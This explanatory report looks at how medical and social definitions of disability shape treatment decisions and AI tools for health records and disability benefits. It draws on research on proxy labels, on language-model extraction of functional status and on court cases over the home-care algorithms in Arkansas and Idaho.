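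In 2007, a disability rights agency in Washington state found that the hospital had broken the law by removing Ashley's womb without a court order, and the hospital accepted the finding. In 2010, a working group that included Diekema and critics of the treatment reported that most but not all of its members could accept growth attenuation, with safeguards, for children with profound and permanent disabilities who cannot walk.

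### Cochlear implants and the idea of cure

People disagree about cochlear implants even when the operation goes well. The implant converts sound into electrical signals and sends them directly to the auditory nerve. An adult who has lost their hearing and wants to follow speech again can choose an implant as they would any other treatment, and many are delighted with it.

The dispute over cochlear implants is mostly about children born deaf. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, who often know no sign language when the child is born and may see the implant as a cure. It does not give normal hearing, and some children benefit much less than others. But in a 2010 study of 188 children who had received implants before the age of five, John Niparko and colleagues found that the children's spoken language improved faster than their progress before the operation would have predicted, and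 that those who had the operation youngest did best.

Many Deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language, not as patients to be cured, and capitalize the word to show this. The psychologist Harlan Lane compared them to an ethnic minority and argued that surgeons should no more operate on a healthy deaf child than on a healthy child from any other minority. Some critics call cochlear implantation erasure because sign languages will lose most of their future signers if nearly every deaf child has an implant and grows up without signing. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of implants for children. By 2000 it had accepted them as one option among several, but it still objected to describing deafness as something to cure.

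A hearing parent can reply to Lane that a child has no duty to keep a language alive. Timing is a harder problem, because waiting until the child can decide would respect their choice, but the implant would then do much less for their speech, so parents who wait are also deciding for the child.

Sign language gives a deaf child full access to a language whether or not a cochlear implant works, and a child can use both. Some clinicians have advised parents against signing in case it slows the child's speech. In 2017 Ann Geers and colleagues found that implanted children whose parents had not signed to them spoke better than those whose parents had, but parents may have kept signing because their child was struggling with speech. A child whose implant fails and who has not learned to sign may reach school without fluency in any language. Parents can avoid that risk without refusing the operation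 if the child also learns sign language.

Kafer and the writer Eli Clare, who has cerebral palsy, criticize cure as a goal more broadly. Kafer objects to seeing medical intervention as the only possible response to disability. Clare points out that a cure is supposed to restore an earlier state, and that someone disabled from birth has no earlier state to return to. Hoping for a cure can also delay spending on things that would help now. Neither opposes medicine itself, and Clare accepts that cures save lives.

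A cure-minded approach has achieved a great deal for people with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Babies with the most severe form usually died before age two. In a trial published in 2017, 51 per cent of babies given the drug nusinersen reached new movement milestones, such as controlling their heads or sitting, compared with none of those given a sham procedure. Disabled adults and families in England then campaigned for the health service to pay for the drug. For them, the harm came from withholding treatment, as it did for the patients with learning disabilities whose doctors ruled out resuscitation because of that label.

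### Where a focus on diagnosis is to blame

The artificial limbs given to children affected by thalidomide fit the criticism of the medical model best. Doctors saw missing arms, tried to replace them, and paid too little attention to what the children could already do. People who advised against signing similarly focused on the child's deafness and neglected the child's need for a language. The diagnosis played a different role in Ashley's case. Her doctors argued that she would not miss her height or her fertility because they expected that she would never develop mentally, but the practical reason for the treatment was to make her easier to lift.

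Lobotomy spread more because doctors accepted weak evidence for it than because of diagnosis. Surgeons did the same operation for schizophrenia, depression and neurosis. Other treatments had failed these patients, and the hospital still had to house them. Nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, also depends on a diagnosis, and a more exact one, but its makers had to test it against a sham procedure before doctors could prescribe it widely.

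Institutions used the shocks and many of the antipsychotic prescriptions mainly because they were convenient, since both can replace staff with the time and skill to find out why someone is distressed. Applying the medical model more strictly would have protected people in these cases. If doctors had prescribed antipsychotics only for confirmed psychosis, the adults whom Sheehan and colleagues studied would have received far fewer prescriptions.

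That protection works only if doctors diagnose honestly. General practitioners in England have recorded a severe mental illness for 7.6 per cent of people with learning disabilities, compared with 1.0 per cent of other patients. Hatton thinks the difference is too large to reflect illness alone, and suspects that some doctors add the diagnosis to justify a drug they are using to control behaviour.

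## How does a definition of disability get built into an AI system?

Developers who train software on health records also train it on any false diagnoses that doctors have entered. But a definition of disability mostly gets into software through more ordinary decisions. Someone has to decide what the program is for, which files it will process and what it should look for in them, and those decisions depend on what that person thinks disability is.

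Newman-Griffis and colleagues call this stage "problem formulation" and divide it into scope, data, use and operational definition. They argue that each decision can look neutral when a designer makes it, but that together the decisions commit the system to a particular view of disability.

### Designing a benefits tool

Their benefits example is a tool that searches an applicant's file for relevant evidence and passes it to a human assessor, with links to the original documents. They think using software to decide who gets benefits would be inappropriate, but that it could help people with a lot of paperwork to read.

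Designers first decide the tool's scope, meaning how much it does and where people will use it. The tool might pick out important facts from a single note, or combine years of physiotherapy records into a timeline. It might be for physiotherapists only, or for every health and social service. The designers build in a definition of disability as soon as they write down which facts are important. The scope can change later, for example if social workers adopt a tool designed for physiotherapists.

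Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest asking whom the data cover, who recorded them and from what point of view, and what each item stands in for. For example, if officials surveyed the kerbs and stairs only near the homes of people who already receive disability benefits, the survey would be useless for judging new applicants because it would contain nothing about them.

Use means who sees the output and what they do with it, including anything else that affects the decision, such as a quota or a tight budget. The operational definition is the working procedure that specifies what counts as a sign of disability in the files, what the tool should display, and how to calculate the second from the first. Developers put most of their effort into the calculation, but the earlier decisions have already determined much of the result.

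Newman-Griffis and colleagues work through the same benefits task under three models of disability:

| Model | Records the tool searches | What it extracts | What the assessor sees | What it might suggest next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical records, application forms, commissioned expert assessments | Descriptions of medical impairments | Medical evidence set against the criteria in the regulations | More medical screening |
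| Social | Professional assessments of daily activity, the applicant's own account, medical records, sensors in the home and elsewhere | Barriers to working and managing daily life | The applicant's account linked to other evidence of the same barriers | An assessment of what the applicant can do, or more questions for the applicant |
| Relational | Health and social services records, social work assessments, the applicant's account of available support | Which services and help the applicant has, and which are missing | Available support set against what the applicant needs | Other programmes and services |

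All three versions could search the same document and extract different facts. Suppose a physiotherapist has written that a man with a spinal cord injury uses a wheelchair and that his sister helps him up the front steps. The medical version would extract the injury, the social version the steps, and the relational version his sister's help. An assessor who read only the extract would get a different impression of him from each version.

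These systems are hypothetical. Newman-Griffis and colleagues know of no AI tool explicitly designed on the relational model, and of only a few that draw on the social model. Their example makes it plausible that definitions change designs, but it can't show how many applicants would get a different decision. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Many people would not want a benefits office to have sensor data from their homes, and an office that knew about the sister might treat her help as a reason to pay her brother less.

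Designers often cannot choose the definition of disability their system uses, though where they can, Newman-Griffis and colleagues' view that bias is avoidable is persuasive. The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits only to people who cannot do substantial work because of a "medically determinable" impairment that has lasted or is expected to last at least a year, or is expected to end in death. In *Information Extraction Framework for Disability Determination Using a Mental Functioning Use-Case* (2022), Zirikly, Desmet and colleagues, including Newman-Griffis, describe plans for software to help the agency's staff apply that rule.

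The agency has received more than two million applications a year since 2004, and the evidence for a single claim can include dozens or hundreds of clinical reports. Zirikly and colleagues argue that a diagnosis is necessary but not sufficient for understanding whether someone can work. They want software to organise the evidence by when a problem occurred, how severe it was, whether it affected work, and who reported it. An official might otherwise miss a single sentence noting that an applicant could not concentrate for more than five minutes. But the statute's definition of disability requires a medically determinable impairment, so the software could not help someone without one qualify for benefits, whatever its designers believed.

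Newman-Griffis and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They note that an agency committed to the medical model may refuse a tool built on another one, and that where records contain nothing about people's surroundings or support, designers cannot build a tool based on a social or relational model until somebody collects that information.

### Proxy labels

Many AI systems learn from past cases. Developers give a program thousands of examples, each with an answer attached, called a label, and adjust the program until its predictions match the labels. Few databases record whether a person needs support, so developers use something already recorded, such as a diagnosis code, the standard code that a clinic or hospital enters for each condition. The code is then a proxy label, which the model learns to predict in place of the need for support.

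Suppose 10,000 people apply for support and 1,000 of them need it. Of those 1,000, 700 have a qualifying code on record. Another 900 applicants have a code but don't need support, perhaps because their condition is mild or their treatment works well. A developer trains a model that predicts the code perfectly, so it selects the 1,600 people who have one. Only 700 of them, or about 44 per cent, need support, and the model misses the other 300 people who need it.

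The developer could truthfully report that the model was 100 per cent accurate, because the test compares its predictions with the codes. Measured against actual need, the model is correct for 8,800 of the 10,000 applicants, fewer than the 9,000 for whom a rule that rejected everybody would be correct. More training data or a better algorithm would not help, since the model already predicts the code without error.

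The 300 missed people are unlikely to be a random selection. To get a code, a person needs an appointment, a doctor who believes them and often a referral to a specialist. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in need can see doctors easily and the other half cannot:

| Access to doctors | People who need support | Have a qualifying code | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 450 (90%) | 50 |
| Poor | 500 | 250 (50%) | 250 |

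Five out of every six people the model misses have poor access to doctors. If an auditor checked for bias by comparing predictions with codes, the model would look perfect for both groups. To find the 250, the auditor would need a separate measure of need, such as in-person assessments of a sample of applicants, whether or not they had a code.

These figures are invented, but real coding is also inconsistent. *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data* (2026) compares health records with patients' own reports, and suggests that clinicians may code traumatic brain injury less consistently than colorectal cancer, which they are more likely to diagnose formally. A person whose memory has been poor since a car crash could easily be among the 300.

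### When cost stood in for need

The best-known real example of a bad proxy label concerns race. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients most needed help.

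The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Among patients who scored high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

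Obermeyer's team told the manufacturer, Optum, which found the same pattern in its own national data. They then worked together on a label that combined health with cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, and told it to stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. Optum replied that hospitals were supposed to combine the cost prediction with other information and doctors' judgement. In 2021 Obermeyer and others published a guide that advises organisations to write down what they want to predict and compare it with what their software predicts.

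The study shows that the problem in the worked example can occur in a widely used product, though it is not evidence about disabled people. Newman-Griffis and colleagues, who took the term "problem formulation" from the study, argue that designers can reduce bias by changing a decision. The study supports this view, since the 84 per cent improvement came from a new label. The team could change the label because the hospital had also recorded patients' illnesses, which were a better thing to predict than cost.

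A proxy can also make disabled people look sicker than they are. Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman (2025), in *Health AI poses distinct harms and potential benefits*, warn about models that estimate frailty from walking speed, grip strength, rate of speech or the number of past operations. A surgeon who trusted such an estimate might refuse a healthy wheelchair user a useful operation because it seemed too dangerous. NICE's first pandemic advice risked the same mistake without any AI. Complete and unprejudiced records would not prevent this mistake, because it comes from assuming that a slow walker must be frail.

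Binkley and colleagues add that disabled patients have sometimes died because doctors withheld treatment. A model trained on those deaths may predict that similar patients will die, which gives doctors a reason to withhold treatment again. Their article is a short commentary and does not test any system in use, so it does not show how common either problem is. They suggest adapting general models with smaller datasets about disabled patients, but this requires records that identify who is disabled. According to *Disability disclosure in healthcare settings for individuals with developmental disabilities* (2025), American health care still has no standard way of collecting this information, despite federal mandates.

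### Precision and recall

Developers describe a system's mistakes with two measures, recall and precision, which a single accuracy figure can hide. Recall is the share of the people the system should have selected that it did select. In the worked example, the model found 700 of the 1,000 people in need, so its recall was 70 per cent. Precision is the share of the people it selected who should have been selected. The model selected 1,600 people, 700 of them correctly, so its precision was 44 per cent.

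Developers can often raise a system's recall by making it less strict, but its precision then falls. If a looser version of the model selects 950 of the 1,000 people in need along with 3,000 others, recall rises to 95 per cent and precision falls to 24 per cent.

If an assessor examines every selected file, the looser version is probably better. The assessor must read 3,950 files instead of 1,600, but can turn down the people who do not need support, and 250 more people who do need it have a chance of getting it. The stricter version leaves out those 250 files, so the assessor cannot correct the mistake. Newman-Griffis and colleagues make the same argument about pieces of evidence within a file. A reviewer can quickly discard an irrelevant passage about a wheelchair, but is unlikely to notice that a relevant one is missing.

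Without a reviewer, the looser version would pay 3,000 people who did not need support. A government worried about cost would probably choose the stricter version and accept more wrongful denials. For some other tasks, precision is more important. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of software that selects patients for research, where it may be better to miss some suitable people than to include unsuitable ones.

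Selecting too many people can also harm them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British authorities used an algorithm to add people to the list of those advised to stay at home. A longer list protected more people from the virus, but it also exposed more people to isolation and made it harder for them to go to work.

Human review works well only if reviewers have enough time. If a benefits office adopts the looser model without hiring more assessors, each assessor has more than twice as many files to review and may start to accept whatever the software ranks highest. The office would then have the looser model's low precision without the careful reading that was supposed to make up for it.

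### What health records leave out

A designer who wants to avoid diagnosis codes could try to use information about function, meaning what a person can do in daily life. Health records often store very little of this in a form that software can easily use. *Functional Measures Are Severely Under-Captured in Electronic Health Records* (Schiltz, Foradori and colleagues, 2020) examined the coded data of 5.2 million Americans aged 65 and over, from 27 health systems, for 2017 to 2019. In that data, 4.2 per cent of people had a code about everyday activities such as washing and dressing, and 3.2 per cent had a code about mobility. None had a code for fine motor skills, or for more complex activities such as shopping and managing money. Far more than 4 per cent of people over 65 have trouble with such things, so a model trained on these codes would treat most of those who have trouble as if they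 had none.

The design of a form affects what clinics record. *A Panel Management Approach Using Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Data* (2025) examined the records of clinics treating chronic pain with opioids. Depression screening had its own field, and clinics documented it for 76 to 98 per cent of patients. Function had no standard field, and clinics documented it for 2 to 60 per cent, even though the reviewers counted any comment in the notes. How well a person with chronic pain can manage is central to their treatment and to any benefits claim, but whether their record mentions it depends heavily on their clinic.

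The evidence of function in applicants' medical records also depends on which professionals they see. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (2022) found that physical and occupational therapists wrote most of the notes on daily activities, followed by nurses, and that billing rules may influence what therapists write. Family doctors asked about daily activities but recorded only limited comments. Nurses often entered their findings in a separate part of the system, where software that searches only the notes would not find them. An applicant who could not get a referral to a therapist may therefore lack evidence of function as well as a diagnosis.

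When designers cannot find information about how people function, they tend to use diagnoses instead. The Hospital Frailty Risk Score, which British researchers published in 2018, estimates older patients' vulnerability from diagnosis codes because administrative data often contain nothing about what patients can do.

### Finding function in the notes

Clinicians write about function in free text, and language models can now turn much of that text into data. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) processed 300,720 discharge summaries from a large American hospital database. The extracted data included each patient's mental state and level of activity on leaving hospital, which the database's existing tables lacked. Doctors who checked a sample of this part found it 97.4 per cent accurate. Processing sixteen sections of every summary cost less than 1,900 euros in fees,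 so money is no longer a good reason to ignore what clinicians have written. However, a discharge summary describes someone leaving a ward that has staff, lifts and wide doors, so it may be a poor guide to how they manage at home.

Ordinary clinical notes are harder. *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models* (Liu, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3, an older open model, on 600 notes from three American institutions. With each patient's notes combined, the model had an F1 score of 0.876 for finding which kinds of mobility the notes discussed. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect system.

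Many of the AI model's errors were guesses that a doctor might also make. For example, from a note of "right hand pain, hand swelling", it recorded that the patient had trouble carrying and handling objects. The researchers had told their human annotators not to count such cases, because the note did not describe what the patient could or could not do. When the researchers counted reasonable guesses as correct, the score rose to 0.962. Choosing between the two scores partly means choosing a definition of disability. Deducing a limitation from a swollen hand means reasoning from the body to the disability, as in the medical model. Requiring a direct statement avoids this, but may exclude people whose doctors wrote down only their symptoms.

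Forty-eight per cent of these notes contained no information about mobility, so even a perfect system would have found none. In 197 of the 222 notes that discussed walking, the patient had difficulty with it, which suggests that clinicians mostly mention walking when something is wrong. When a note doesn't mention walking, the patient may walk well, or nobody may have asked.

Therapists' notes contain more information about function, but each note covers only part of it. In *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*, Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to score patients on eighteen abilities, such as eating, dressing and climbing stairs, from 1 (total assistance) to 7 (complete independence). The model found enough information to score only 33 per cent of the items. Where therapists had formally assessed the patient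 on the same day, 77.7 per cent of the model's scores were within one point of theirs.

One point on this scale can separate a person who needs supervision from one who manages alone with a walking frame. Repeating a patient's previous formal score produced a smaller average error than the model did (0.65 points against 0.83), but that method can never detect whether a patient has got better or worse. The hospital chose a model small enough to run on its own computers so that patients' notes did not leave the building. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still could not properly score an ability the therapist never mentioned.

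Designers therefore have to decide how their system should treat information that is missing from a record. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had language models answer "yes", "no" or "not documented" to seventeen questions about each discharge summary, including whether the patient had a cognitive impairment or lacked social support. Murin put the same questions to a small model in three wordings and compared the answers for 6,500 summaries. Of the disagreements, 68.6 per cent were between "no" and "not documented", and 1.9 per cent were between "yes" and "no". In an early version, for example, one wording produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the other two produced "not documented".

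The difference between "no" and "not documented" may not matter to a researcher counting diagnoses, since neither answer adds a case. For someone claiming benefits, however, "no" is evidence against the claim, while "not documented" is a reason to ask. If a designer allows only "yes" and "no", the system treats anything a busy doctor didn't ask about as evidence that the applicant is well. Switching to a larger model with the same wording changed the answers even more than rewording the questions did. A routine software upgrade could therefore change what an agency's assessors see about applicants without anyone deciding to change the rules.

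The three wordings agreed about 96 per cent of the time on patients' level of function at discharge. Murin did not compare the answers with a human reading of the notes, so this figure measures consistency, not accuracy.

A single sentence in a prompt can also contain a definition of disability. In *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability* (2025), researchers used a model to identify patients who could walk without help or equipment. The model at first counted people who walked with assistance as able to walk, so the researchers added an instruction not to count anyone who uses a walking aid. That was reasonable for their purpose. But if a benefits office reused the prompt, a woman who gets everywhere she needs to with a stick would be recorded as unable to walk, while removing the instruction would mean that a man who can barely cross a room with a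 frame was recorded as able to walk.

Some of the information an assessor needs is seldom in the patient's record. Newman-Griffis, Hurwitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *A roadmap to reduce information inequities in disability* that clinicians rarely write down patients' own goals and views, and have no standard way to measure patients' surroundings. They describe two imaginary patients who have the same condition and get the same result on a walking test. Any system that relies on the test would fail to distinguish them, even though one has what they need to get around and the other faces barriers everywhere. The researchers hope that language software will make it easier to collect such details from patients in their own words.

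## What has happened when software decided who gets disability support?

American agencies and insurers have used software to help decide who gets disability support, and how much, for almost two decades. The US Social Security Administration uses software mainly to speed up approvals. Arkansas and Idaho used it to set how much help disabled people received at home, and both states lost in court. The court records are unusually detailed about what went wrong, including how much of it involved diagnosis.

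### The Social Security definition

Social Security has the clearest pathology-first definition of disability in wide use. The law requires a "medically determinable" impairment, and under the agency's regulations, an applicant can establish one only with signs or laboratory findings recorded by a doctor or another approved clinician. An applicant's own account of pain is not enough, and neither is a diagnosis without such findings.

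Staff then work through up to five questions and stop when one of them settles the claim.

| Step | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the applicant earn more than a set amount ($1,690 a month in 2026, for someone who is not blind)? | Refuse | Step 2 |
| 2 | Does the applicant have a severe impairment that has lasted or should last a year, or end in death? | Step 3 | Refuse |
| 3 | Does the impairment meet or equal an entry in the Listing of Impairments? | Approve | Step 4 |
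| 4 | Can the applicant still do a job they held in the past five years? | Refuse | Step 5 |
| 5 | Could the applicant adjust to other work, given their age, education, experience and remaining abilities? | Refuse | Approve |

The Listing of Impairments is a catalogue of conditions arranged by body system. A few entries require little beyond a confirmed diagnosis, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement) or most cases of Down syndrome. Most entries also require a certain level of severity. One way to meet the epilepsy entry is to have a generalised seizure at least once a month for three months in a row despite taking the prescribed treatment. The criteria for damaged joints include whether the person needs a walking frame, two sticks or a wheelchair. The person with severe arthritis in Newman-Griffis and colleagues' example could qualify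 under the Listing if scans showed the damage. Without medical findings, the same person would be refused at step 2, no matter how much difficulty they had climbing stairs.

In steps 4 and 5, which concern function, staff estimate the most the applicant can still do and compare it with the demands of various jobs. They consider little about the applicant's surroundings. Under the statute, it does not matter whether a suitable job exists near the applicant's home, whether there is a vacancy, or whether an employer would hire the applicant. A supporter of the social model would object to that provision at least as much as to the Listing.

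Staff have also relied on poor job information, from a federal directory of occupations last updated in 1991. In June 2024 the agency told them to stop citing 114 of the listed occupations as grounds for refusal, because so few of those jobs still exist. Refusing someone support because they could do a job that no longer exists is a wrongful denial caused by outdated data.

### Software that looks for approvals

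The Social Security Administration has run a statistical model over new applications across the country since February 2008, according to its *Fast-Track Processes*. The model flags claims that staff are very likely to approve and for which medical evidence is easy to get. A second fast track, Compassionate Allowances, selects claims by the name of the condition. It began in 2008 with 50 conditions, and the agency added 14 in August 2026, bringing the total to 314, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Social Security adds 14 health conditions to disability fast-track list* (2026) reports. Most are cancers, brain disorders and rare childhood illnesses. Over 1.2 million people with these conditions have won approval through this fast track, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security Administration adds 14 illnesses to compassionate allowances list*.

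The Social Security Administration says in *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* that it can approve some of these claims in days instead of months. Both tracks are still running, and in August 2026 the agency issued new staff instructions for them, *Processing Quick Disability Determination (QDD) and Compassionate Allowances (CAL)*.

Relying on diagnosis works well here. A diagnosis of aggressive cancer predicts inability to work about as well as anything could, and the patient might die before a full assessment of function was finished. The design also limits the harm from mistakes, because an examiner still reviews any claim the model misses in the ordinary way. The applicant waits longer but doesn't lose the benefit.

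Some applicants are more likely to benefit than others. A model that screens for readily available evidence will tend to favour applicants with regular doctors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2017 that the Social Security Administration had no systematic way of choosing conditions for the list and relied partly on suggestions from patients' organisations. It also found that the software could miss applicants who misspelled the name of their disease. Outsiders cannot easily check the statistical model. The agency's catalogue entry for the data behind it, last modified in May 2026, describes the data as information that could give people an unfair advantage.

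Other tools read documents. IMAGEN searches medical records and points staff to relevant passages, much like the medical version of the benefits tool that Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagined. Insight checks the text of hearing and appeal decisions and warns staff of possible errors. The agency's 2023 AI inventory listed both, along with models that pick out decisions likely to be wrong so that someone can review them. Some of those models cover refusals, which is useful because federal law requires the agency to review at least half of state offices' approvals but sets no such quota for refusals. There is little public evidence on whether any of these tools has changed how many people get benefits.

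### How often human decisions are wrong

Any automated system should be compared with the people it assists or replaces, who make many mistakes. In 2004 the economists Hugo Benítez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust studied people in a national survey of older Americans who had applied for disability benefits between 1992 and 1996. They compared the agency's final decision, after any appeals, with whether each applicant had told the survey they were disabled. They treated both as imperfect measures of a true condition that nobody can observe directly, and assumed that neither was biased towards finding people disabled or fit. On that assumption, they estimated that about 20 per cent of the people who received benefits were not disabled, and that about 60 per cent of those refused were disabled.

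The second figure is easy to misread because it is a share of the people refused. Suppose an office approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 400. At these rates, 120 of the people approved are not disabled, and 240 of the people refused are disabled and were wrongly denied. The office has refused 240 of the 720 disabled applicants, or a third.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about bias. Someone who has stopped working may describe themselves as disabled partly to explain why, although their survey answers did not affect their benefits. People may also use a looser standard than the statute, in which case some of the 60 per cent were correctly refused under a harsh rule. The applicants were all middle-aged or older, and the decisions are thirty years old.

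Hamish Low and Luigi Pistaferri, also economists, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by fitting a model of people's working lives to data on wages, spending, health and disability benefits. They found that the programme refused many disabled applicants and accepted some healthy ones. In 2019 they linked survey answers to the agency's own records and found that women with a severe, permanent impairment that limited their work were 20 percentage points more likely to be refused than similar men. Differences in health, pain thresholds and readiness to apply did not explain the gap. The extra refusals came at step 5, after staff had accepted that the applicant had an impairment, because the agency was more likely to decide that a woman could find other work.

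Examiners also disagree with each other. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that about 23 per cent of applicants could have been approved or refused depending on who handled the claim.

A developer who trained a model to predict past awards would be using a proxy label containing all these errors, including the bias against women. But software might also do better than people. Benítez-Silva and colleagues built a statistical rule from health measures the agency already considers, and it made significantly fewer errors than the agency. They scored the rule against the same survey-based standard, which gives it an advantage, so their result shows only that an improvement is plausible.

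### Arkansas and the hours of care

Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, pays for health care for Americans with low incomes. States can also use it to pay for help at home for people who qualify for a nursing home. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, received 56 hours of help a week from Arkansas, the most the state allowed. An aide got her out of bed in the morning and put her back at night. In 2016 an assessor typed Dobbs's answers into a computer as usual, and her allowance fell to 32 hours, although her condition had not improved.

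Arkansas had changed how it turned an assessment into hours of care. Previously, a nurse visited, asked questions and used her own judgement to set the hours. *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who later sued the state, describes the new procedure. The nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm, sixteen pages long in print, now determined the hours. It used about sixty of the answers to place each person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month.

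Brant Fries, a health researcher at the University of Michigan, had developed the grouping with interRAI, an international network of researchers. The grouping estimates how much care one group needs compared with another. Arkansas chose the number of hours for each group, and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had based them on.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services said it made the change because the federal Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. State officials also said that leaving the allocation to nurses invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That concern is credible in general, given how much Social Security examiners disagree, but recipients pointed out that the state had produced no evidence of either in Arkansas.

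A state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Others gained hours, but the department gave no figures on the size of the changes in either direction. Around 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year. Most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of those hours. People with large cuts are more likely to call a lawyer, so we cannot work out the average cut from these cases. The Legal Aid clients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told WMUK (2025) that they had conditions such as quadriplegia and advanced multiple sclerosis, which he described as "things that don't get better".

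The recipients who sued said they had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A summary of the same case by Midpage (2017) lists going without food, sitting in soiled clothes, missing treatment and a higher risk of falls among the consequences.

#### What caused the cuts

Some people lost hours because of mistakes in the software. In a federal trial in 2016, De Liban asked Fries to work out by hand which group Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs, belonged in. His answer differed from the state's, and its lawyer had to tell the court that the state had used the wrong calculation. A software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had reduced care for about 19 per cent of recipients, though he called the choice between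 versions marginal and not an error. The company had also failed to code cerebral palsy properly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Its president accepted that this was the company's fault.

In both cases, people got too little help because the software failed to account for their cerebral palsy, which was supposed to count in their favour. Applying the medical definition correctly would have given many of them more hours, the opposite of what a critic of the medical model would predict.

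According to Legal Aid's guide, the questions covered diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and pneumonia, treatments such as dialysis, and functions such as turning over in bed and using the toilet. "Eating" meant getting food into the mouth, not preparing it, so someone who could hold a fork but not cook would look independent on that item. De Liban also came across an amputee whom an assessor had recorded as having no foot problems because the foot was missing. That mistake fits Newman-Griffis and colleagues' criticism, since the question was about a body part when the assessor needed to know how the person got about. However, this is one anecdote, and nobody has counted how many hours people lost in this way.

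The state's choice of how many hours to give each group probably mattered more, because it could have set them too low even if the software had sorted everyone perfectly. Home care also saves the state money. The department itself estimated the total yearly cost at about $18,170 for someone in the programme and $50,100 for someone in an institution. Not all of that difference is a saving, since people in institutions may need more care, but cutting someone's hours until they have to move into a nursing home costs the state more than it saves.

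Secrecy and a weak appeals process then kept the mistakes from being corrected. The head of the responsible division and members of his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. By De Liban's count, 196 people appealed at one stage and nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that recipients who had not appealed had given up their right to object, although those recipients could hardly have appealed against a coding error that the department itself had not noticed.

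#### The ruling and the next tool

Legal Aid won the federal case in November 2016 because the state had not explained the cuts properly to recipients. In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change, and he barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it adopted the rule properly. He did not decide whether the hours were sufficient or whether the algorithm counted the right things. The Associated Press (2018) said the decision affected about 8,000 people.

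Winning the case over notice gave recipients limited protection, because a state can give proper notice of a bad rule. The department soon issued an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Arkansas could not return to the old system either, because a federal official told the state that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the same newspaper.

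In 2019 Arkansas adopted a technically simpler tool, which seems to have done at least as much damage as the old one. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, says that the new tool found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their help before they could appeal. One woman's care ended on the day the department received her letter of appeal, according to KHOZ, a local radio station. The state settled the resulting lawsuit for $460,000 and agreed to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

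Other states make similar choices. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, compares the algorithms that five states use to decide who is eligible for home care. A related fact sheet, Upturn's *Calculated Need* (2026), says that a person who qualifies in one state may not qualify in many others. Missouri also uses an interRAI assessment, but counts only some of the answers and requires 18 points. Moving to another state doesn't change a person's body, diagnosis or abilities, so a different result must come from the states' thresholds and which answers they count.

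### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's software set yearly budgets in dollars for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in a Medicaid programme that paid for support in their homes and communities. In 2011 many of them learned that the state was cutting their budgets. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on their behalf in 2012. They said in their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that the cuts were as large as 42 per cent and that the state regarded its methods as secret.

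The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho eventually obtained the formula and explained how it worked in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor visited, talked to the person and a relative or guardian, and filled in a form. For using the toilet, for example, the choices were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The software began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining items.

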